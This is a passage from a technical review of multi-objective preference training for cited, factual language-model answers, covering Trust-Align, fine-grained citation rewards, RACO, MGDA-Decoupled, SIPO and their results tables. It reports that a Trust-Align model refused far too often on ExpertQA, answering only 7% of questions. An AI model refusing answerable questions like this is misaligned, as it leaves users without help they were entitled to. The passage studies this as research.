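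Users may also care about individual answers rather than averages. Someone who needs an answer that is both reasonably complete and reasonably well cited isn't helped by a system that gives complete but badly cited answers half the time and incomplete but well-cited ones the other half. A system whose answers are consistently acceptable on both criteria could be more useful, even if both of its average scores are lower. Neither adding the average scores nor setting a minimum for each average accounts for that preference.

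Weighted sums can also work poorly because of a model's limitations. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, they did poorly on non-convex fronts, and a smooth version of Tchebycheff scoring was the most robust alternative. In theory, randomised policies should avoid the problem, so the trained networks presumably couldn't represent or learn the right mixtures. Tchebycheff scoring also needs an estimate of the ideal result, which is usually unknown at the start.

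It is unclear how much this matters for language models in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains networks to edit other networks, compared linear weights with a method that can reach dents in the front. On a bias-reduction task, the two fronts looked similar, though linear weights needed more settings to cover the same range. In *Harmony Harness*, the fronts were so narrow that on one benchmark a single harness was best on both criteria.

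Choosing which weights to try may be the more common problem. In the second toy problem with $x = 0$, the two extremes tie when the first reward has a weight of about 0.41. With a small β, almost any other weight gives nearly all the probability to answers near one extreme, so six evenly spaced weights could produce six models clustered at the two extremes. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* also warns that different weights can produce similar models, and proposes training several models jointly so that they cover different parts of the front. *SURF* (2026) instead adjusts the weights so that the models are evenly spaced along the front.

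## Joint training for cited answers

PA-RAG trains for each criterion in a separate round, but other researchers train for similar criteria all at once. Some build one DPO dataset that covers every kind of mistake, and others use reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each criterion.

### One dataset for five kinds of mistake

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built a joint DPO dataset with a method they call Trust-Align. Under their standard, the model should answer only from the documents and refuse if the documents contain none of the correct claims. It can fail in five ways: missing correct claims, answering when it should refuse, refusing when it should answer, citing redundant documents, or citing documents that don't support the statement.

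They made the pairs in four steps:

1. They chose about 10,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists) and ELI5 (mostly "how" and "why" questions). For each one they retrieved 100 documents and found five that covered the correct answers as well as all 100 did.
2. They combined each question with different mixtures of useful and irrelevant documents, which gave about 70,000 prompts. Some prompts contain only documents that look relevant but don't answer the question.
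3. For the chosen answer, GPT-4 joined the known correct claims and their citations into a response. If the documents were no use, the chosen answer was a refusal.
4. For the rejected answer, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answered every prompt and made at least one mistake in about 41,000 cases. Song and colleagues ranked these by severity and kept roughly the worst half, leaving 19,000 pairs.

Severity is a weighted sum of the five mistakes. The two refusal mistakes each have a weight of 0.50, missing claims 0.40, redundant citations 0.34 and unsupported statements 0.26. In the example about American independence, the miscited answer has a citation precision and recall of zero, so its severity is 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60. The thin answer misses half the claims, so its severity is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and it is less likely to be selected.

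These weights affect which mistakes appear in the training data, but they don't specify how the model should trade one criterion for another. The dataset would pair the good answer with the miscited one or the thin one, but never those two with each other. The chosen answer should be at least as good as the rejected one on every criterion, so pairs where the criteria conflict rarely arise. This method requires an answer that is good on every criterion, and GPT-4 could supply one only because the source datasets list the correct claims.

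### What the combined score measures

Song and colleagues evaluate their models with Trust-Score, the average of three scores:

- **Correctness** is the share of correct claims in the response, counting only claims that the documents contain, so a model can't gain by remembering the rest. It combines an average over the questions the model answered with an average over those it should have answered.
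- **Refusal** measures how well the model separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.
- **Citations** combines Gao and colleagues' citation recall and precision.

Trust-Align had a better Trust-Score than every baseline in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA, where the documents contain answers to 64% of the questions. FRONT is an earlier method for training models to cite.

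| Training | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusal | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 99% | 62.25 | 41.62 | 66.14 | 56.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69% | 52.35 | 66.06 | 80.95 | 66.45 |
| Trust-Align | 56% | 53.94 | 65.49 | 88.26 | 69.23 |

Trust-Align cites much better than FRONT but has a lower correctness score. Song and colleagues explain that a model that answers nearly everything rarely misses an answerable question, which raises its correctness. Refusal also strongly affects the total score. A model that never refuses scores 39 for refusal on ASQA and 23 on QAMPARI, where most questions are unanswerable. Trust-Align's total on QAMPARI is 36 points higher than FRONT's, and refusal accounts for 16 of those points.

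DPO itself added less than these comparisons suggest. It beat supervised fine-tuning in 26 of the 27 combinations, but by an average of only 2.6 points. In PA-RAG, most of the improvement in citations also came before DPO.

The models also sometimes refuse far too often. About 31% of the questions in ExpertQA, a dataset they had not trained on, appear to be answerable, judging by the refusal score of a model that answers everything. After Trust-Align, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7% of the questions. It had the best citation score of any model on that dataset, 78.35, but a correctness score of 11.72. Its Trust-Score was still 49.0, well above FRONT's 40.5 with the same model.

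### What each kind of mistake contributes

To see whether every kind of mistake was needed, Song and colleagues removed each group in turn and retrained Llama-2-7B:

| Training data | Trust-Score: ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | Citations: ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 67.51 | 51.75 | 44.75 | 83.94 | 51.33 | 48.43 |
| No missing claims | 66.06 | 50.36 | 41.77 | 81.20 | 46.17 | 38.28 |
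| No citation mistakes | 65.98 | 50.81 | 43.26 | 81.51 | 46.91 | 42.81 |
| No refusal mistakes | 66.24 | 51.29 | 42.72 | 81.85 | 48.12 | 41.18 |

Each group raises the overall score by half a point to three points, but the groups don't seem to improve separate skills. Removing the missing-claims group lowered the citation score more than removing the citation-mistakes group did on all three datasets, and it slightly raised correctness on ASQA, from 52.48 to 53.29.

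One likely reason is that many rejected answers contain several mistakes while the chosen answer contains none, so a pair meant to teach completeness can also teach citation. Another is that training on any of the three reduced datasets made the model answer more often (77% to 79% of the time on ASQA, instead of 65%), and answering more unanswerable questions tends to produce unsupported statements. The experiment is therefore good evidence for including varied mistakes, but weak evidence about how much one criterion helps or harms another.

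Removing all the unanswerable questions hurt performance much more. Llama-2-7B then answered every question on ASQA, and its Trust-Score fell from 67.51 to 56.10. The citation score fell by almost seven points, although every remaining pair had a well-cited chosen answer.

### Rewards for each sentence and citation

A DPO label covers a whole answer, even if only one citation in it is wrong. Reinforcement learning can be more precise. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. They then used three rewards, each attached to a particular place in the response:

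| Criterion | Reward | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.2 for each expected fact included, −0.2 for each one missing | End of the response |
| Citation recall | +0.2 for each sentence its citations support, −0.2 for each other sentence | End of the sentence |
| Citation precision | +0.2 for each relevant citation, −0.2 for each irrelevant one | Closing bracket of the citation |

If several rewards fall on the same token, the method adds them, then subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The good answer about American independence has two correct dates, two supported sentences and three relevant citations, for a total of 1.4. The thin answer gets 0.6, because the penalty for its missing date cancels the reward for the date it includes. The miscited answer gets −0.6.

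Because these are sums and not averages, the model doesn't gain by stopping early. A supported sentence with one good citation adds 0.4, and an unsupported sentence with one bad citation subtracts 0.4, so adding a sentence raises the expected reward if it is more likely than not to be supported. Supplying a missing fact adds another 0.4, enough to offset the penalty for one unsupported, badly cited sentence. However, well-cited padding also earns a reward.

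Huang and colleagues compared these separate rewards with giving their total at the end of the response. On ASQA, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 67.99 to 72.38 with the separate rewards and to 70.12 with the single total. They got better results from rejection sampling, which generates several candidates for each sentence, keeps the partial answers with the highest rewards, and trains the model to imitate the best complete answer. Rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning worked best overall. It raised correctness on ASQA from 35.56 to 40.05 and citation precision to 76.33. On ELI5, citation recall rose by 11 points and precision by 15, while correctness fell from 12.03 to 11.54.

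They also removed rewards, using rejection sampling and a separate model for each dataset:

| Rewards | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation recall | QAMPARI: correctness | QAMPARI: citation recall | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.24 | 77.65 | 17.48 | 20.62 | 11.87 | 61.27 |
| Correctness only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 23.12 | 15.99 | 13.60 | 41.06 |
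| Citations only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 12.62 | 20.31 | 11.17 | 62.92 |

On ASQA, adding the citation rewards to the correctness reward lowers correctness by one point and raises citation recall by 28 points. On QAMPARI, it lowers correctness by 5.6 points and raises citation recall by only 4.6. Equal weights can therefore suit one kind of question and not another. Huang and colleagues always removed the two citation rewards together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewarding citation recall from that of rewarding citation precision.

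Training on correctness alone also made the answers longer, from 51 to 56 tokens on ASQA and from 11 to 15 on QAMPARI, as the model tried to include more of the expected facts. After training on citations alone, the ASQA answers also averaged 56 tokens.

A better balance of rewards wouldn't fix most of the citation errors that remained. In a sample of 30 responses from the best model, 63% of the errors came from misreading the passages, 32% were redundant citations, and 5% came from mixing up passage numbers.

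### Preventing short, safe answers

Rewards based on averages have a well-known weakness, which is that one safe sentence can score as well as a page of careful work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, studied this with long answers that a model writes from memory, without documents or citations. A program called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results support, the reward is

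$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms cover factual precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The scores are averages over six datasets, and the win rate is against the original model:

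| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. Its answers are full of true statements that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer to a question about who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration lawyer, then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law. A reward for detail prevents answers with too little information but encourages padding, so training also needs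 a reward for relevance.

Chen and colleagues set λ = 0 for their main model, so it had no separate reward for detail, but it still produced 23% more supported claims than the original. The 1 in $F/(T+1)$, which they added to avoid dividing by zero, probably helped by discouraging very short answers. One correct claim by itself scores only 0.5, while ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so the 1 makes little difference to longer answers.

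The detail term lowers the standard for extra claims. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the model adds ten more. Without the detail term, about 73% of the new claims must be supported for the reward to rise. With λ = 0.1, this falls to 64%, so the model can raise its reward by adding claims that are less reliable than the rest of the answer.

Other designs deal with omissions more directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both precision and recall, the share of all relevant, correct facts that appear in the answer. It calculates recall during training using a checklist of facts prepared in advance. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a pass-or-fail score for accuracy with a penalty for answers that lack detail. The penalty is zero for a detailed, comprehensive answer and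 0.5 for one that adds only some relevant information.

Protection of this kind matters more when scoring is pass-or-fail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with Chen and colleagues' reward and with a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims passes a binary test like this 82% of the time, but one with fifty passes only 36% of the time.

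### Rewarding evidence only when the answer is right

Research agents search the web repeatedly before writing an answer, so they can also save effort by looking for less evidence. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that agents rewarded only for a correct final answer learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the others.

Their remedy is to break each question into a list of facts that the agent should establish. A fact counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward is

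$$R = (1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha\, C\, E$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. $E$ is the share of facts established, divided by the highest share among the answers sampled for the same question. With α = 0.3, a correct answer with the best evidence gets 1, a correct answer with half as much evidence gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0. The method considers at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing everything they find.

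Multiplying by $C$ turned out to be essential. These are the average scores of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four search benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Correct answer only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| Evidence counts if the answer is correct (α = 0.1) | 30.8 |
| Evidence counts if the answer is correct (α = 0.3) | 36.6 |
| Evidence counts if the answer is correct (α = 0.5) | 32.4 |
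| Evidence counts for every answer (α = 0.3) | 27.1 |

An ordinary weighted sum of the rewards (last row) did worse than no reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues explain that early in training, when few answers are correct, a wrong answer with good evidence can score above the average, and training then makes it more likely. This is a practical argument against adding rewards together, even with sensible weights.

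The evidence reward also made agents cite more pages. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved, the agent cited 3.8 pages before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on correct answers alone, and 4.3 with the evidence reward. Out of about 10 facts, it established 4.5, 4.0 and 5.2 respectively. The method depends on questions with a single correct answer and clues that can be listed in advance.

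### Changing the criteria during training

Open-ended reports have no answer key. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues that their quality has many dimensions, which vary with the question, so a fixed formula rarely captures it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore update the criteria as the model learns. A language model reads search results and writes a list of requirements for each question. During training it compares the agent's latest answers and adds new requirements, including penalties for bad habits. The main reward is

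$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $J_k$ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the answer meets requirement $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight, which is negative for a bad habit. After each step, the method drops requirements that give every answer the same score and keeps those that best separate the answers.

A second reward, for citations, gives 60% of the weight to an average F1 score, which combines how fully the cited text supports each claim with whether that text is relevant. The other 40% goes to the share of citations that point to a real source. For example, an answer might have one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim and one that needs a citation but has none. If their F1 scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, and all the citations point to real sources, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73.

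This reward alone would be easy to exploit. A claim that needs no citation gets full marks without one, so an answer could score 1 with a single good citation and a string of truisms. The list of requirements prevents this by specifying content the answer must include. A model could also get perfect citation precision by copying its sources word for word, which the penalties discourage.

Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a test of scientific literature questions that also scores citations. Updating the requirements improved results by up to two points compared with keeping the original list.

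The citation reward may have mattered less than its careful design suggests. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps. When they split one run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, the results were comparable. They conclude that the main reward drives the improvement. But both branches came from the same run, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would perform if it never had a citation reward.

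### From fixed pairs to online training

Most recent systems here use online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. *GenProve* (2026) uses GRPO with one reward for content and another for identifying the exact source sentences. *O-Researcher* (2026) also uses GRPO, with weights of 0.6 for report quality, 0.2 for sensible tool use and 0.2 for format. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, with scores on several dimensions. The Baidu search design that Li and colleagues describe still uses DPO, through PA-RAG.

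*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, describes DPO as weak at balancing several objectives and at working out which steps in a long task led to success. The second criticism is stronger. MODPO and Trust-Align show that DPO can handle several criteria, but a fixed set of preference pairs can't include the new searches and bad habits that appear as an agent learns.

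In Chen and colleagues' direct comparison, the DPO model reached almost the same precision as the main GRPO model, 67.8% against 68.1%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, against 54.4%. The win-rate gap overstates the advantage of online training, because they chose the DPO pairs for factual precision and similar length, while the GRPO reward also covered relevance. The GRPO model trained on precision alone, a fairer comparison, had a win rate of 43.5%. By that measure, online training accounts for about six points of the 17-point gap and the relevance reward for the other eleven. DPO pairs that also took relevance into account might have closed much of the gap.

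Online training also takes a lot of compute. Shao and colleagues used 27,000 GPU hours for their final run, compared with 136 for supervised fine-tuning. DPO may still be the sensible choice for a model that answers from documents already in its prompt.

None of these papers compares staged and joint training for correctness and citations on the same model and data. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains in stages, but it separates planning from answering rather than one criterion from another. PA-RAG's mixed round is closer to the comparison needed, but it left out citations. Trust-Align's data would suit a better test because Song and colleagues have already sorted the mistakes by type. Training one copy of a model on the missing-claims, refusal and citation pairs in turn, and another copy on the same pairs together, would show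 whether training in stages makes a difference.

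## Handling conflicts between criteria: correcting the update or selecting the data

Joint training with fixed weights often improves one criterion and worsens another, even when some update would improve both. Some researchers change how training combines the gradients, because a weighted sum of them can point in a poor direction. Others remove or replace preference pairs on which the criteria disagree, because those pairs give the model conflicting training signals. Two papers from 2026 argue for keeping many of these pairs.

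### A weighted step that makes citations worse

The gradient of a loss records how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of the completeness loss is (1, 0), the gradient of the citation loss is (−0.5, 1), and the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is

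$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.7, 0.2)$$

For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient with the update. For completeness this is 0.7. For citations it is −0.35 + 0.2 = −0.15, so the citation loss rises. The damage is avoidable, since the update (0.5, 0.5) would lower both losses. (If the two gradients were perpendicular, the weighted sum would improve both criteria and there would be nothing to correct.)

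Chen and colleagues propose a correction called RACO in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one network on several tasks, to DPO losses. CAGrad searches near the weighted gradient for the update that does most for whichever criterion gains least. Each step of RACO goes as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss for each criterion on a batch of pairs, and its gradient $g_i$.
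2. Add the gradients using the developer's weights, which gives $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
3. Choose correction weights $p_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. The setting $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
4. Clip the correction weights, so that any $p_i$ larger than $w_i$ becomes $w_i$.
5. Rescale the clipped mixture of gradients to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and update the model with the result.

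In the example with $c = 0.4$, $g_0$ has length 0.728 and the correction has length 0.291. The expression in step 3 is 0.99 with all the correction weight on completeness and reaches its minimum, 0.18, with all of it on citations, so citations gets all the weight. The correction is then (−0.13, 0.26), and the update becomes (0.57, 0.46), which improves both criteria.

| Method | Update | Gain in completeness | Gain in citations |
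|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| RACO, $c = 0.4$ | (0.57, 0.46) | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CAGrad without clipping, $c = 0.8$ | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RACO, $c = 0.8$ | (0.74, 0.78) | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Clipping does not change the update at $c = 0.4$. It cuts the correction weight on citations from 1 to 0.2, but the correction weight on completeness is zero, so the mixture still points along the citation gradient and step 5 restores its length. With two criteria, clipping changes the update only if both correction weights are above zero, they differ from the developer's weights, and the gradients do not lie along the same line. Here that requires a $c$ above about 0.75. At 0.8, plain CAGrad improves both criteria equally despite the developer's four-to-one preference for completeness, and clipping restores some of that preference.

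### A different route to the same place

Clipping can also make the less important criterion worse. Chen and colleagues work through a case with two prompts, criteria that disagree on both, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95:

| | Loss, weight 0.05 | Loss, weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
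| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad without clipping improves both criteria in its first step. RACO harms the low-weight criterion more than the plain weighted sum does. A developer who gives a criterion a weight of 0.05 may well accept that harm, but it is a poor result for a method meant to resolve conflicts.

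Chen and colleagues prove that, with two criteria, clipped CAGrad guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss at each step as unclipped CAGrad, and a larger one whenever clipping changes the update. The proof does not compare clipped CAGrad with other methods. By the same measure, the best correction would point along the weighted gradient, which amounts to ordinary weighted training with a larger step. In the table, ordinary weighted training has the lowest weighted loss after 100 steps.

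RACO's convergence theorem has a similar implication. RACO converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as ordinary weighted training does. In the two-prompt example, all three methods are approaching losses of about 3.00, 0.05 and 0.20, and the weighted sum has almost reached them. RACO therefore changes the path training takes but, in simple cases, not where it ends. The path can still matter, because developers usually stop fine-tuning well before it converges, and a large network may have many points where training could converge. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

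When two criteria disagree about which response in a pair is better, correcting the update cannot help on that pair alone, because any step that lowers one criterion's loss raises the other's. Training can improve both criteria only by using differences between pairs.

### RACO's results on summaries and safety

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 examples from a dataset of Reddit posts, each with two summaries. Human annotators had chosen the better summary, and a program labelled the shorter one as more concise. The two labels conflict in 60% of the examples. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B with quality weights from 0.2 to 0.8. They compared RACO with AMoPO and with the weighted DPO loss, which is RACO without the correction.

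With unequal weights, the two baselines generally improved the criterion with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. For example, on Llama with a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO had the best Pareto front for both models.

These scores come from 2,000 held-out pairs, not from new summaries. The score for each criterion is the average of $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x))$. On a conflicting pair, the quality and conciseness scores always add up to one, so any gain in quality is an equal loss in conciseness. If the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, RACO's gains on both criteria must come from the 40% or so of pairs where the labels agree. RACO seems to have learned more from those pairs while the conflicting ones pushed it in opposite directions. This is a real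 benefit, but it does not resolve the disagreements.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained for summary quality and faithfulness to the post, and two judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 posts. RACO again had the better Pareto front, with the largest advantage at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

The safety results on BeaverTails are more mixed. GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, compared RACO's answers with each baseline's on four models. RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. With a weight of 0.2, it won only 43% against one baseline on Qwen3-4B-Base and lost narrowly to both baselines on Gemma3-4B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases the baselines became more harmless by giving up a lot of helpfulness, a trade-off this judge would reward.

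Removing the clipping made the fronts worse, mostly at the extreme weights. Without it, CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the criterion that mattered least. The best $c$ varied between models, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models to 0.8 for the base models, so RACO gives developers another setting to tune.

### MGDA and the problem of scale

An older approach, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), doesn't need preset weights. It finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If that vector isn't zero, a small step against it improves every criterion. For the completeness and citation gradients above, the coefficients are 0.54 and 0.46, and the update (0.31, 0.46) improves both criteria by 0.31.

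MGDA minimises the length of a weighted average of the gradients, so it tends to put more weight on short ones. A criterion that the model already nearly meets has a short gradient, so MGDA can give most of the weight to a criterion that needs little improvement. One remedy is to scale every gradient to length one, but then that criterion counts as much as those the model is still far from meeting.

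Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, divide each gradient by its loss instead:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\left\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\right\|, \qquad c_i \geq 0,\quad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

The method then applies the coefficients $c_i$ to the original gradients. A loss divided by the length of its gradient roughly estimates how far the model is from the minimum, so a criterion with a high loss and a small gradient gets a larger coefficient.

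Their toy problem has two losses that share a minimum at (0, 1):

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\left[\exp\big((\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 1)^2\big) - 1\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is a shallow bowl. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is zero everywhere on a circle of radius one and rises steeply on either side of it. Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where the losses are almost equal (2.08 and 2.16), but the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_2$ is eight times as long as that of $\mathcal{L}_1$. With equal weights, the update would follow the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_2$ and make $\mathcal{L}_1$ worse. MGDA-Decoupled gives $\mathcal{L}_1$ a coefficient of about 0.91, and the resulting direction lowers both losses.

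| Method | Steps to reach the minimum |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with gradients scaled to length one | 319 |
| GroupDRO (more weight on higher losses) | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| MGDA | Stalls on the circle |

The problem clearly shows the effect of scale. However, its two losses share a minimum, so there is no trade-off to make, and every method except MGDA eventually reaches that minimum. The losses for helpfulness and brevity may not share one.

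Vári-Kakas and colleagues then trained two small models on UltraFeedback, which rates answers for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. These are the net win rates (wins minus losses, in percentage points) for Gemma-2-2b:

| | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
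|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

In a separate judgement of overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled raised Gemma's net win rate by 2.3 points, from 13.8%. No other method improved Gemma by a statistically significant amount. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, every method produced a significant improvement. MGDA-Decoupled produced the largest gain, 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for MGDA with gradients scaled to length one.

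These gains are small, and on Gemma the advantage over equal weights is less than one point on every criterion. Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that beating equal weights on all four criteria puts the method closer to the Pareto front, but their significance tests compare each method only with the untrained model. Unfortunately, they also left ordinary MGDA out of this experiment. Every DPO loss starts at 0.693, and dividing all the gradients by the same number changes nothing, so MGDA-Decoupled and MGDA take the same first step. If the four losses stayed close during the single pass through the data, the new scaling may have contributed very little.

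Vári-Kakas and colleagues give sensible reasons for the modest results. Both models were already instruction-tuned, honesty and truthfulness overlap considerably, and all four sets of labels cover the same answers. They also needed β = 0.5 for stable training, and a large β pulls every criterion's gradient towards the reference model, which hides some of the conflict. A test on completeness and citations, with more pairs like the miscited and thin answers, would be more demanding.

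### Blaming the pairs

Li and colleagues, whose counts of conflicting pairs were given earlier, think the problem starts in the data, before any gradient is computed. They trained Alpaca-7B on sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. As the share of conflicts rose, the Pareto front got steadily worse with both MODPO and DPO soups, a method that trains a separate model for each criterion and averages their parameters. At 90%, the DPO soups were hardly better than the model before alignment. Conflicts hurt results on helpfulness and harmlessness more than on correctness and verbosity.

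In DPO soups, each model trains on only one criterion's labels, so conflicting updates can't explain the result. Where the criteria disagree on a pair, the two models learn opposite preferences, and averaging the models cancels much of what they learned. Correcting the gradients would not prevent this.

However, this experiment doesn't show whether the front falls because conflicting pairs do harm or because they replace more useful ones. The sets are the same size, so the one with 90% conflicts has only a tenth as many agreeing pairs as the one with none. Agreeing pairs are useful because they show the model answers that are better on both criteria, which is what it needs to learn.

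Removing conflicts also had a drawback. The fronts from the cleaner sets were higher but narrower, so changing the weights had less effect on the model. This makes sense, since if the criteria agree on every pair, the same response is preferred whatever the weights are.

Li and colleagues propose to repair the conflicting pairs. Given one answer that is better on the first criterion and another that is better on the second, they look for a third that beats both on everything. For the miscited and thin answers about American independence, this would be the good answer, with both dates and correct citations. Their method, SIPO, has the model write such answers itself:

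1. Train one model per criterion with DPO, and combine their next-word predictions under several sets of weights to produce a range of answers.
2. Have the combined models criticise each answer from the point of view of each criterion, then revise it.
3. Estimate each criterion's reward from the DPO models, and keep an answer only if it beats both originals on every estimate.
4. Pair the surviving answer with each of the originals, and train on these new pairs.

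On BeaverTails, SIPO raised the average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness by 2.1 and 3.0 over the baselines. It also beat the best alternative, which was to combine the models' predictions without further training. Skipping the filter lowered performance more than skipping the revision. On HelpSteer, further training on unfiltered answers was sometimes worse than no further training.

The filter relies on models trained on the same conflicting labels, and it made mistakes. Li and colleagues scored the new answers with independent reward models and found that the HelpSteer answers were better on both criteria. On BeaverTails, the new answers were much more harmless but slightly less helpful than the more helpful of the originals. The Pareto front still improved mostly in helpfulness, and it isn't clear why.

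When Li and colleagues applied SIPO to pairs on which the criteria agreed, instead of conflicting pairs, they found no improvement and sometimes a decline. SIPO adds new and often better answers, which might have helped on any data, so this result suggests that its benefit depends on the conflicts.

Repair also requires an answer that is good on every criterion. Such an answer usually exists when the task is to answer with citations, and Trust-Align pairs each faulty answer with one from the start, but there may be none when the criteria are detail and brevity.

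### Selecting the pairs where the criteria agree

Selecting data is cheaper than writing new answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, start from a dataset in which each pair has a label for only one criterion. They train a small reward model for each criterion and use these models to estimate what the other criteria would say about the pair. The preference divergence is

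$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{j \neq k}\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $k$ is the criterion that supplied the label. It is negative when the other criteria support the label and positive when they oppose it. Adding this term to the DPO loss, with the margin multiplied by the number of criteria, gives MODPO with equal weights, although Zhang and colleagues derive it separately. They use it mainly as a filter. They keep the pairs with the most negative divergence and train on those with ordinary DPO.

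The scores for Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length, at two levels of conflict in the data. The model scored 14.0% before preference training.

| Training | Share of pairs used | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on everything | 100% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
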